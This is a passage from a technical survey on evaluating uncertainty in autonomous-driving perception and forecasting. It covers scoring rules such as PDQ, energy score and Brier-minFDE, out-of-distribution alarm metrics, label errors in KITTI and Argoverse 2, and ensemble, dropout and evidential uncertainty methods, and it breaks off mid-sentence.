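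$$\text{PDQ}=\frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}}\sqrt{Q_S\,Q_L}}{N_{\text{matched}}+N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}}$$

If a detector matches two pedestrians, each with label quality $Q_L=0.9$ and spatial quality $Q_S=0.4$, each match contributes the geometric mean of the two, 0.6. If the detector also misses one pedestrian and outputs one false box, PDQ is 1.2/4, or 0.30.

PDQ counts missed objects, but it counts a false box just as heavily. Most detectors output many more false boxes than there are objects, so deleting boxes still raises the score. The table shows this for Hall and colleagues' strongest conventional detector, a version of Faster R-CNN tested on everyday photographs, and for Ammirato and Berg's entry in a contest on simulated images, described in *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019).

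| Detector and score cut-off | False boxes | Missed objects | PDQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 0.05 | 130,009 | 6,859 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, 0.5 | 20,444 | 12,258 | 11.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, 0 | 41,771 | 7,978 | 5.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, 0.5 | 2,875 | 10,546 | 15.8 |

Ammirato and Berg also found that they got the highest PDQ by setting every remaining score to 1.0, since label quality counts only for matched boxes. Shrinking all boxes by 10% raised PDQ further, from 16.4% to 18.1%. They came second in the contest but acknowledged that setting the scores to 1.0 made them less meaningful than the detector's original output.

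Harakeh and Waslander tested the spatial part of PDQ with boxes of equal variance. A box that was 15 pixels too small on every side got a spatial quality of 52%, while one that was 14 pixels too large got 50%, despite its smaller error. For a car deciding how much room to leave, a box that is too small is usually the worse mistake. PDQ is also defined on image pixels, so it does not apply directly to 3D boxes.

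### Proper scoring rules

The contest entry could gain by replacing its probabilities with false certainty because PDQ is not a *proper scoring rule*. A rule $S$, where lower is better, is proper if no forecast $p$ has a better expected score than the true distribution $p^*$:

$$S(p^*,p^*)\le S(p,p^*)\quad\text{for every } p$$

If only the true distribution reaches the minimum, the rule is *strictly* proper.

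The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If detections of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1.0 gives 0.30. With the absolute difference instead, 0.7 would give 0.42 and 1.0 would give 0.30, so overconfidence would do better and the score would not be proper. Expected calibration error is not proper either, because a detector can reach zero by giving every box the overall success rate.

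### Scoring box variances

A predicted mean and standard deviation imply intervals of every size. For a Gaussian, the true value should lie within one standard deviation of the mean in about 68% of cases. If $\hat\pi(p)$ is the share of true values that actually lie inside the intervals with nominal coverage $p$, the *miscalibration area* is

$$\text{MCA}=\int_0^1\big|\hat\pi(p)-p\big|\,dp$$

If errors are Gaussian and every stated $\sigma$ is half its correct value, the nominal 68% interval contains only 38% of the true values, and the area is about 0.20. If every $\sigma$ is instead twice its correct value, the same interval contains 95%, and the area is again about 0.20. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a car that leaves too little room from one that leaves too much. It also pools cases, so a detector whose variances are too wide for near pedestrians and too narrow for far ones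 can score well.

Beemelmanns and colleagues compute this area only for matched boxes, as is usual, because a box without a real counterpart has no error to measure. But matching also excludes the largest position errors, where an accurate warning would be most useful. With a 2-metre matching limit, for example, a box placed 3 metres from a pedestrian's true position counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as a missed object, so the box's variance is never tested.

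The negative log-likelihood, which the previous section introduced as a training loss, can also serve as a score. For a whole box $z$ with predicted mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is, apart from a constant,

$$\text{NLL}=\tfrac12(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)+\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma$$

It is proper and *local*, meaning that it depends only on the density at the true value. The *energy score* is proper but not local. It draws samples $Z$ and $Z'$ from the predicted distribution and compares their distance from the truth with their distance from each other:

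$$\text{ES}=\mathbb{E}\,\|Z-z\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Z-Z'\|$$

The first term is small when the samples lie near the truth, even if none matches it exactly. The second improves the score when the samples are spread out, so making all the samples identical is not always the best strategy.

For one coordinate that is off by 1 metre, the two scores are:

| Stated $\sigma$ | Negative log-likelihood | Energy score |
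|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 6.61 | 0.86 |
| 1 m | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 m | 1.42 | 1.03 |

Likelihood penalises overconfident predictions most, while the energy score most penalises predictions that are too wide. Harakeh and Waslander found the same pattern in real detectors, where the choice of score could reverse a ranking. They compared two versions of DETR, one trained with likelihood and the other with the energy score. On correct detections in images that differed from the training data, the version trained with likelihood had a better likelihood but a much worse energy score, because its distributions were too wide.

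The energy score, by contrast, can miss overconfidence. Networks trained with another loss, direct moment matching, predicted the narrowest distributions. Their energy scores were similar to those of the networks trained with the energy score, and only likelihood showed that they were overconfident. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend reporting both likelihood and the energy score. *UncertaintyTrack* (Lee and Waslander, 2024) does so for a detector that supplies a tracker with driving data.

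Harakeh and Waslander also divide detections into groups before averaging. Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 count as correct, those between 0.1 and 0.5 as badly placed, and those at 0.1 or below as false. This includes many poor boxes that a strict matching rule would discard. False boxes have no true position, so Harakeh and Waslander score only the class probabilities for them, with "background" as the right answer, and report how wide the box distributions are. They leave out missed objects.

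(A common signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs is also called an "energy score". It is computed from a network's logits and does not compare a prediction with the truth. *Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) discusses both under the one name.)

### Scoring forecasts

The basic measure of a forecast path is its distance from the path the road user takes. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, define average displacement error as the mean distance over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) as the distance at the last one. Forecasting models usually output several paths, or modes, with a probability for each. Benchmarks often report minFDE, which ignores these probabilities and uses only the error of the path that ends nearest the true endpoint.

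Likelihood includes them if each mode $k$ has a probability $\pi_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$ around its path $\mu_k$:

$$\text{NLL}=-\log\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Negative log-likelihood heavily penalises a forecaster that gives almost no probability to what happens. However, it has no lower limit, so easy cases can dominate the average. Because parked cars stay still, a forecaster can improve its score on them almost without end by shrinking the spread of its predictions. A dataset full of parked cars may then hide poor forecasts for the few pedestrians who move.

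The Argoverse 2 benchmark uses Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty based on the probability $p$ of the nearest path:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE}=\text{minFDE}+(1-p)^2$$

If the nearest path ends 0.8 metres from the truth and had probability 0.3, the score is 0.8 + (1 − 0.3)² = 1.29. The formula adds metres to a squared probability, so complete certainty in the wrong path adds no more to the score than one extra metre of error. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road, and a second forecaster gave crossing a probability of only 0.05 but predicted her final position to within 0.3 metres. It scores 1.20, which is better than 1.29 because lower scores are better, although a planner using the second forecast would have had less reason to slow down.

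With more than two paths, the penalty is not proper either. Suppose three paths have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the nearest. Stating those values gives an expected penalty of 0.324, but stating two-thirds, one-third and zero lowers it to 0.300. The penalty therefore rewards a forecaster for ruling out the least likely path, which may be the one where a child runs into the road. The full Brier score, which also includes the squared probabilities of the paths that did not occur, would remove this incentive.

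Waymo's motion forecasting benchmark uses mean average precision, adapted from object detection. It counts a predicted path as correct if the path stays close enough to the true one, sorts the paths of many road users by confidence, and measures precision as the confidence cut-off falls. It does this separately for different kinds of movement, such as driving straight or turning left, and averages the results so that common straight paths do not hide poor forecasts of turns. Only the order of the confidences affects the score, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged. A high score therefore does not show that paths given a confidence of 0.3 are correct 30% of the time.

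### Scoring alarms

Monitors for unfamiliar input output a score $s$, and the most common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random shifted case scores above a random familiar one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{shifted}}>s_{\text{familiar}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{shifted}}=s_{\text{familiar}})$$

AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a car has to use one. FPR@95 is the share of familiar cases that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of shifted cases. The two metrics can give different impressions of the same monitor. On highway recordings, Guo and Su's monitor reached an AUROC of 93% but had an FPR@95 of 24%.

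Neither measure depends on how rare shifted cases are. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is shifted and a monitor has an FPR@95 of 24%. Out of 100,000 frames, it would flag 95 of the 100 shifted ones and almost 24,000 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 250 would be real. Some papers use the same name, FPR@95, for the share of shifted cases that a monitor misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar cases.

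The score also depends on which shifted cases are in the test set, since adding easy ones raises the average without improving the monitor. Oksuz and colleagues took a detector trained on everyday photographs and tested it on three unfamiliar image collections. Its AUROC was 84% on the collection most similar to the training photographs and 99.8% on the least similar, which showed house numbers. The pooled AUROC was 94%.

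A *retention curve* shows whether uncertainty estimates identify errors. The evaluator removes cases one by one, starting with the least certain, and plots the average error of those that remain. If nine forecasts are off by 1 metre and one by 11 metres, the average error is 2 metres. Removing the worst forecast first cuts this to 1 metre, while removing one at random leaves it at 2 metres on average. The area under the curve is a common summary, but it depends on accuracy as well as uncertainty, so an accurate forecaster with useless uncertainty estimates can score better than a poor one with good estimates. Another limitation is that a car on the road can't discard uncertain cases and must still respond to a pedestrian whose forecast is uncertain.

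All these measures treat cases as separate, whereas a car meets them in sequence. Guo and Su therefore use two measures of time. If a shift starts at step $\nu$ and the alarm sounds at step $T$, they are

$$\text{delay}=\sup_{\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+\mid\text{history before }\nu\big],\qquad \text{time to false alarm}=\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$$

Detection delay is the average wait for an alarm after a shift begins, in the worst case over every possible start time and earlier history. Time to false alarm is the average time until an alarm when no shift ever happens. Because a monitor can avoid all delay by always sounding, or all false alarms by never sounding, a fair test requires a minimum time to false alarm and favors the monitor with the shortest delay.

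Guo and Su's monitor tracks the errors of past forecasts, so it also needs observations of what road users did next. The final error of a forecast three seconds ahead can be measured only three seconds after the forecast is made.

### Which measures reflect danger on the road

Detection delay is the metric closest to a physical consequence, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres during a 1.5-second delay. But the formula does not include where the car is heading, and the score is the same whether a shift affects only parked cars or hides pedestrians.

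The detection measures also ignore how much an error matters for driving. A false box in a hedge adds as much to D-ECE as one in the car's lane, and PDQ gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a missed parked van. *LFA* (2026), which trains a monitor to predict a camera detector's failures, uses a more relevant label. It marks a whole frame as an error if the detector misses any object, because averaging precision over classes can hide individual misses. But this label still treats a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one on the far pavement.

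Evaluators could compute any of these measures only for road users within the car's stopping distance, or penalize overconfidence more than caution. They would then need enough such cases, because scores based on few cases are unreliable, as they are in small bins. The most direct test is to give the estimates to a planner in simulation and count collisions and unnecessary braking. But the result also depends on the planner, since one that ignores uncertainty will drive the same way whether the estimates are good or bad.

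## When the labels themselves are uncertain

Tests of a detector compare its output with labels, usually boxes drawn by people, and treat the labels as the truth even though annotators have to estimate too. A lidar records only the sides of an object facing it, so someone drawing a box around a parked van sees points along its rear and one side and has to guess where the front ends. In a camera image, the van may hide a woman's legs, and the annotator must decide where her feet would be. People also disagree about whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and whether a dark shape 80 metres away is a person.

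### A correct model that looks overconfident

Suppose a detector estimates a pedestrian's distance with an error of σ = 0.1 m and states that figure correctly. The labels have an independent error of σ = 0.2 m. An evaluator sees only the difference between the two, which has a spread of

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.22\text{ m}$$

The detector's nominal 68% interval then contains only about 35% of the labels, so the detector looks badly overconfident even though its predicted uncertainty is correct.

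Training on such labels causes the opposite problem, because a variance head learns from the same differences and settles near 0.22 m. It will look well calibrated in tests but overstate the detector's real error by more than a factor of two. An evaluator who knew the label noise could subtract it, but the result is sensitive to small mistakes in the noise estimate. Assuming 0.21 m instead of 0.20 m would put the detector's own error at 0.08 m instead of 0.10 m.

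Errors that all the labels share are harder to notice. If the training and test labels both place moving cars half a metre too far forward, the network learns the same offset, so its predictions match the test labels closely and its predicted variance is small.

Missing labels distort class confidence in a similar way. Suppose 90 of 100 detections scored 0.9 contain a real pedestrian, but the annotators overlooked ten of those people. The measured precision is then 80%, so a calibrated detector appears overconfident by ten percentage points.

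### How often labels are wrong

For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers label KITTI and the validation set of Cityscapes, another street-image dataset, from scratch. Some workers marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people voted on each object's class. The table compares the original and new labels, with counts given as percentages of the number of original boxes. "Badly placed" means that the old and new boxes have an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. "Large, clear objects" are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 0.8, based on the votes.

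| Objects counted | Missing | Badly placed | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all visible objects | 57% | 18% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, outside "don't care" regions | 17% | 17% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, large, clear objects outside those regions | 1.0% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all visible objects | 12% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Cityscapes, large, clear objects | 4.7% | 5.6% | 0.4% |

The first row doesn't reliably measure annotators' mistakes, because KITTI deliberately leaves objects unlabelled in its "don't care" regions. Cityscapes also labels some rows of bicycles as a group, which accounts for some of its missing boxes. For large, clear objects, badly placed boxes are the most common error in both datasets. Experts who checked samples of the new labels found that these still missed 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes, compared with 41.5% and 11.1% for the original labels.

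Label error rates for pedestrians are high even under strict counting rules. An earlier study of 1,497 KITTI images, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had a missing or badly fitting box, depending on which small or ambiguous figures were counted. *AutoVDC* (2025), which tests an automated tool for finding annotation errors, identified 39 wrong labels in a KITTI test set, some of them for objects almost completely hidden in the image. A camera detector that outputs nothing for such an object is scored with a miss it could not have avoided.

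Detectors can also learn a dataset's omissions. RT-DETR, a query-based detector trained on the original KITTI labels, dropped from an average precision of 78.5% on those labels to 27.3% on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which was not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. A low confidence score from the trained detector may therefore mean that KITTI's annotators would have skipped the object, so a planner should not treat it as evidence that nobody is there.

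Lidar timing adds an error that grows with speed. A spinning lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. Datasets give all boxes in a sweep the same timestamp, but annotators seem to have fitted many boxes to points that the lidar recorded earlier or later. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) estimated where the boxes should have been. They moved each lidar point to where it would have been at the timestamp, then searched for a smooth path along which the boxes fitted these points.

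Some of the original boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres. In ten sequences from the Argoverse 2 dataset, the standard deviation of the error was about 0.45 m along the direction of travel and 0.18 m sideways. In ten sequences from MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks, it was 0.85 m and 0.40 m. These figures cover only objects moving at 3 metres per second or more, and the Argoverse 2 sequences were the ones with the fastest traffic. The problem is smaller for a pedestrian, who walks about 15 centimetres during a sweep. Nearby cars had errors as large as distant ones. The boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in MAN TruckScenes.

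Justo Miro and colleagues then added random errors of about this size to the Argoverse 2 validation labels. The average precision of VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector, fell from 30.5% to 26.0%. This 4.5-point drop is larger than VoxelNeXt's 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. The real errors probably have a smaller effect in ordinary traffic, since the error sizes came from unusually fast sequences. Still, a two-point gap between detectors may be weak evidence of which one locates cars better.

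### Giving each box a distribution

The direct way to measure the spread in box labels is to have several people draw a box around the same object. In their 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues had three annotators box each marked pedestrian, but merged the results into a single box. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Spatial Uncertainty in Object Detection*, proposed to infer the spread from the lidar points instead, and Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Labels Are Not Perfect*, developed the method further. It assumes that each point comes from the surface of the object's box, plus some noise, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which boxes could plausibly have produced the points:

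$$p(\text{box}\mid\text{points})\;\propto\;p(\text{box})\prod_k p(\text{point}_k\mid\text{box})$$

The distribution is centred on the annotator's box, and the lidar points determine only its spread. A side with no points can move much further than a side with many before the box fits the points worse. In a worked example with three points on two sides of a car, the hidden sides were about three times as uncertain as the visible ones. On KITTI and Waymo Open, the corner nearest the lidar was the most certain, and uncertainty increased with distance.

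Real datasets have no perfect boxes to check the inferred uncertainty against, so Feng and colleagues rebuilt nearly 300 scenes in a simulator and added errors of up to a metre to the exact labels. The inferred uncertainty rose steadily as the labels got worse. The method also estimates a noise level, 0.2 m for KITTI and 0.3 m for Waymo. This is roughly the typical distance between lidar points and the surface of the box, not the label error, and part of it arises because cars are not box-shaped.

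A more serious limitation is that the method assumes annotators' boxes are right on average. The timing errors in Argoverse 2 violate this assumption, so the method would centre its distribution in the wrong place there.

The same two papers use these distributions to score detectors. Ordinary IoU treats all parts of a labelled box as equally certain. Their replacement, Jaccard IoU (JIoU), describes the label and the prediction by densities $f$ and $g$, which are high where the object is most likely to be, and compares the two:

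$$M(a)=\int_{A\cup B}\max\!\left(\frac{f(b)}{f(a)},\,\frac{g(b)}{g(a)}\right)db,\qquad \text{JIoU}=\int_{A\cap B}\frac{1}{M(a)}\,da$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are locations, and $A$ and $B$ are the areas where $f$ and $g$ are above zero. If both boxes are certain, the formula reduces to IoU. If the label is split evenly between two possible boxes and the prediction matches one of them exactly, JIoU is 0.5.

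Feng and colleagues rescored six lidar detectors on KITTI using JIoU. Average precision fell by 3.6 to 5.3 points, and the top two detectors swapped places, with STD leading PointRCNN by 0.4 points under IoU but trailing it by 1.4 under JIoU. JIoU is a fairer measure when the far end of a van is hidden from the lidar, but it also hardly penalises a box that stops short on the hidden side, where a pedestrian may step out.

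Label variance can also go into training. Instead of a single target value, the network gets a Gaussian around the label $\bar y$ with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{label}}$, and learns to match it with its own estimate $\hat y$ and $\hat\sigma$:

$$L=\log\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{label}}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}^2+(\bar y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}$$

The extra term stops $\hat\sigma$ from shrinking to zero when the network fits a label closely, and it reduces the influence of boxes with doubtful labels on training. Inferring the label variances from the lidar points raised a detector's average precision for cars on KITTI by 3.6 points on easy cases, 1.6 on moderate ones and 0.4 on hard ones. A simpler rule that set the variance from the number of lidar points gained slightly more on hard cases (0.6). Using a fixed variance of 1 for every label lowered average precision on easy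 cases from 89% to 69%.

These gains are in accuracy, but the loss may make the predicted variances worse. The loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the label variance plus the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. If label errors are independent noise, that squared difference already includes their variance, so $\hat\sigma^2$ includes it twice. In the pedestrian example, the network would learn a σ of 0.30 m, three times its real error.

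### Votes instead of a single class

For class labels, several annotators can vote, and the share of votes for each class becomes a *soft label*. If eight of 11 people call the woman with the bicycle a pedestrian and three call her a cyclist, the soft label is 0.73 and 0.27. The usual classification loss is then lowest when the network outputs those two probabilities, whereas with the majority label it is lowest when the network is certain that she is a pedestrian.

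Eleven votes give only a rough estimate. If eight of the 11 agree, the share among a much larger group of voters could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.90. The wording of the question also affects the labels. In the 2025 study, asking "Is it a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues concluded that cheap corrections of this kind create more errors than they remove. They got better results by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what it was doing, then multiplying the two shares.

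Annotators may also choose a class because it is suggested on screen. In the 2026 study, the suggested class received an average probability of 0.89 on Cityscapes, compared with 0.83 from other annotators who saw no suggestion. No such bias appeared on KITTI.

Training on soft labels has helped only a little so far. Penquitt and colleagues trained two detectors on hard labels and on soft labels. With soft labels, RT-DETR's calibration error on everyday photographs fell from 3% to 2.4%, but YOLOv8's improved on only two of four datasets. The researchers suggest that loss functions designed for hard labels limit the gain.

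### What human disagreement can measure

Annotators' votes are reasonable ground truth for how ambiguous an image looks to people, so they can be used to check a detector's uncertainty about a single object, which ordinary calibration cannot do. Across the detectors and datasets that Penquitt and colleagues tested, average precision did not correlate with how closely class probabilities matched the votes, so accuracy scores cannot replace this check.

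Experts also disagree about labels. Three experts rated about 200 KITTI objects, chosen to include many ambiguous cases, and the researchers sorted the ratings into "clearly", "maybe" and "not" the proposed class. In 26% of cases, an individual expert's rating fell in a different category from the average of all three, even though that average included the expert's own rating. A detector that disagrees with one person's label on such objects is not necessarily wrong.

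Annotators can agree on a wrong label, since they may all misread the same blurred shape. They may also have different evidence from the detector. Annotators looking at a dark photograph may split evenly over how to label a figure that the lidar outlines clearly, and a detector using both the camera and the lidar should be more confident than they are.

Human disagreement is also a poor target for epistemic uncertainty. Annotators would probably all recognise a motorised tricycle as a vehicle, but a detector trained without any examples of one should report high uncertainty.

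### Only one future is recorded

Researchers can ask more people to label an uncertain bounding box, but they cannot observe the other ways a recorded scene might have unfolded. A woman waiting at the kerb may cross or stay, and the recording shows only one outcome. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a basic difficulty for forecasting models, which must learn several possible paths, and a confidence for each, from one observed outcome per scene.

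Observing only one outcome per scene also limits testing. If a model gives a pedestrian a 0.3 probability of crossing and she crosses, the forecast may still have been exactly right. An evaluator has to collect many scenes in which the model predicted 0.3 and count how often people crossed. With 100 independent scenes, the observed crossing rate for a perfectly calibrated model would typically differ from 0.3 by about five percentage points through chance alone. Reducing that error to one point would take about 2,100 scenes. Annotators' predictions could not replace this count, because they would measure human expectations and could all be wrong in the same direction.

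Checking a predicted probability takes far more data when the event is rare. If a model gives a child running into the road a probability of 0.02, then 1,000 such scenes should contain about 20 cases, but chance could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. The evaluator could not tell whether the true risk was 0.02 or 0.03.

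## Ensembles, dropout and single-pass estimates of model ignorance

A variance head may predict low variance for unfamiliar objects, such as a motorised tricycle, so engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much several networks' predictions differ.

### Several networks, or one network run several times

To build a *deep ensemble*, engineers train the same architecture several times, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples each time. Every network then processes the same image, and the software averages their class probabilities. Feng and colleagues cite findings that five networks are enough, but the computation needed to train and run them grows in proportion to their number.

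*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in this method they leave it on and run the same image through the network 10 to 50 times, with different units switched off each time. The justification is that training with dropout approximately fits a probability distribution over networks, and each run draws one network from that distribution.

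The uncertainty estimate depends on the share of units switched off, which the engineer has to choose. *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (Bhandary K, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, 2020) applied dropout to a network that assigns a class to every lidar point. The network was overconfident at low dropout rates and underconfident at high ones. High rates also reduce accuracy. In *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues, 2024), which classified every pixel of Cityscapes street images, a dropout rate of 50% cut the average overlap between predicted and labelled regions from 77% to 66%.

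### Measuring disagreement

For class probabilities, the usual measure of disagreement is the epistemic part of the entropy formula introduced earlier. With $M$ networks, it is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part:

$$I = H\Big[\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big]-\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m]$$

This is the *mutual information* between the class and the choice of network, which measures how much knowing one would reveal about the other. The table shows three cases, each with two networks and the classes "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian". All values are in bits.

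| Probabilities of "pedestrian" | Total | Average of the two entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the formula distinguishes networks that contradict each other from networks that are both unsure, but it cannot detect an error that both networks share. The last row could describe a correctly detected pedestrian, or a life-size cardboard figure outside a shop that both networks mistake for one. This could happen if the training data contained no such figures and both networks learned to rely on a human outline. They would then make the same confident error, and the disagreement would be zero. Adding more networks would not help if they all learned the same rule from the same data.

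Bhandary K and colleagues found that a single network and ensembles of two to 20 networks all scored zero for labelling motorcyclist points. The ensembles' entropy was relatively high for motorcyclists, though, so their uncertainty gave some warning of these errors.

For a box coordinate, the software can combine the networks' means $\mu_m$ and variances $\sigma_m^2$ in a similar way:

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

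Suppose five networks place a pedestrian at 39.8, 39.9, 40.0, 40.1 and 40.2 metres, each with σ = 0.3 m. The combined σ is 0.33 m, only slightly more than each network's own. If they place a tricycle at 14.0, 14.5, 15.0, 15.5 and 16.0 metres with the same σ, the combined σ rises to 0.77 m. Treating the five boxes as independent measurements, as *BayesOD* does with overlapping boxes from one network, would give a combined σ of 0.13 m in both cases and hide the disagreement.

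Five values give only a rough estimate of spread. Even if the networks' errors followed a bell curve, the measured standard deviation would typically be off by about a third.

### Cheaper ensembles

A *sub-ensemble* saves computation by sharing most of the network. It has one encoder, which turns the image into internal features, and several separately trained output heads. Landgraf and colleagues compared this with the full methods, using a network that estimates the class and depth of each pixel. In the table, a wrong pixel counts as flagged if its uncertainty is above the average for its image.

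| Method | Class overlap (IoU) | Calibration error | Wrong pixels flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 73.8% | 2.8% | 59% | 22 ms |
| Dropout at 20%, ten runs | 73.8% | 2.0% | 59% | 202 ms |
| Ten heads, shared encoder | 74.9% | 0.9% | 70% | 212 ms |
| Ten full networks | 75.5% | 1.5% | 61% | 743 ms |

The shared encoder gave better uncertainty estimates than ten full networks in less than a third of the time. The ten networks took 34 times as long as one, when they should take about ten times as long, so part of that time probably comes from the implementation. However, Landgraf and colleagues tested only the single network and the full ensemble in simulated fog and rain, not the shared encoder. Sharing may be riskier in those conditions, because if the encoder gives a tricycle the same features as a car, every head receives the same misleading input.

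*BatchEnsemble*, which Wen, Tran and Ba proposed in 2020, saves memory instead. The members share one large weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and each member rescales its rows and columns with two short vectors of its own:

$$W_m = W\circ(r_m s_m^\top)$$

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so five BatchEnsemble members need about 1.01 million weights instead of the five million needed for separate copies. Each member still does its own calculations, although a graphics processor can handle them together.

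*Multi-input networks* (Havasi and colleagues, 2021) save computation as well. During training, one network receives, say, three different images at once and learns to output a separate prediction for each. In use, it receives the same image three times, and the three predictions act as an ensemble. The network needs enough spare capacity to learn several nearly independent solutions, and a small detector in a car may not have it.

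*GroupEnsemble* (2026) adapts the idea to query-based detectors by giving a single detector five groups of queries, each of which produces its own set of boxes from the same image features. The five networks in the "deep ensemble" used for comparison also shared a frozen encoder and differed only in their later layers, so the comparison is narrower than the name suggests.

### Distance and density in one run

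Some methods avoid sampling by measuring how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. But training a classifier only requires features that separate the known classes, so the network may discard whatever distinguishes a tricycle from an ordinary car and give both the same features. This is called *feature collapse*.

*Distance-aware* networks try to prevent this by making the feature function $h$ roughly preserve distances between inputs:

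$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|$$

The lower limit stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same representation, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in that representation. SNGP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, encourages both properties by limiting the size of the weights in a network with skip connections. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. "Distance" is used loosely here, since two images of the same street can differ more in their pixels than two images of which only one contains a child.

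Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses similar limits but keeps the ordinary classifier. Like Heidrich and colleagues' method for occupancy grids, it fits a Gaussian to the features $z$ of each class $c$. It then adds these up, weighting each by how common the class is:

$$p(z)=\sum_c p(z\mid c)\,p(c)$$

A low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the class probabilities estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The two measures are on different scales, so they cannot be added to give total uncertainty, unlike the terms for an ensemble.

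Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (DDU), found that feature density worked for pixels with one Gaussian per class for the whole image. In everyday photographs, entropy was high mainly along the edges of objects, whereas density could also be low across a whole region that the network had misclassified. DDU distinguished correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones better than dropout or an ensemble at most thresholds. It took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three networks and 1,577 for five dropout runs. But the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the result concerns errors on familiar input. Heidrich and colleagues provide evidence more relevant to driving. In their occupancy network, feature density recognised simulated faults better than a five-network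 ensemble did.

The choice of density model also affects speed. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried two on the queries of a 3D detector. Gaussian mixtures took 0.58 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. A more flexible neural density model took 8.99 milliseconds and improved calibration only slightly.

### Evidential networks and their critics

An *evidential* classifier outputs an amount of evidence $e_c\ge0$ for each of $K$ classes. These amounts set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities:

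$$\alpha_c=e_c+1,\qquad S=\sum_c\alpha_c,\qquad \bar p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{S},\qquad u=\frac KS$$

Here $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$, and $u$ measures the lack of evidence. With three classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of one third and $u$ is 1. With nine units of evidence for each class, the probabilities stay the same but $u$ falls to 0.1. The output of a single run can therefore differ between an unknown object and a familiar but ambiguous one.

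Evidential regression does the same for quantities such as a pedestrian's distance. The network outputs a best guess and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

*ELLIPSE* (2026) applies evidential learning to a robot's planned waypoints. It argues that evidential methods suit real-time robotics because they estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one run, while dropout and ensembles are too slow.

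The theoretical objection is that training may not teach the network how much evidence it has. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman made this argument in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022). A label records what an object was, but not how uncertain the network should have been about it. Take a common loss, the expected squared error. If the predicted distribution over the probability of "pedestrian" has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the label $y$ is 1 or 0, the loss is

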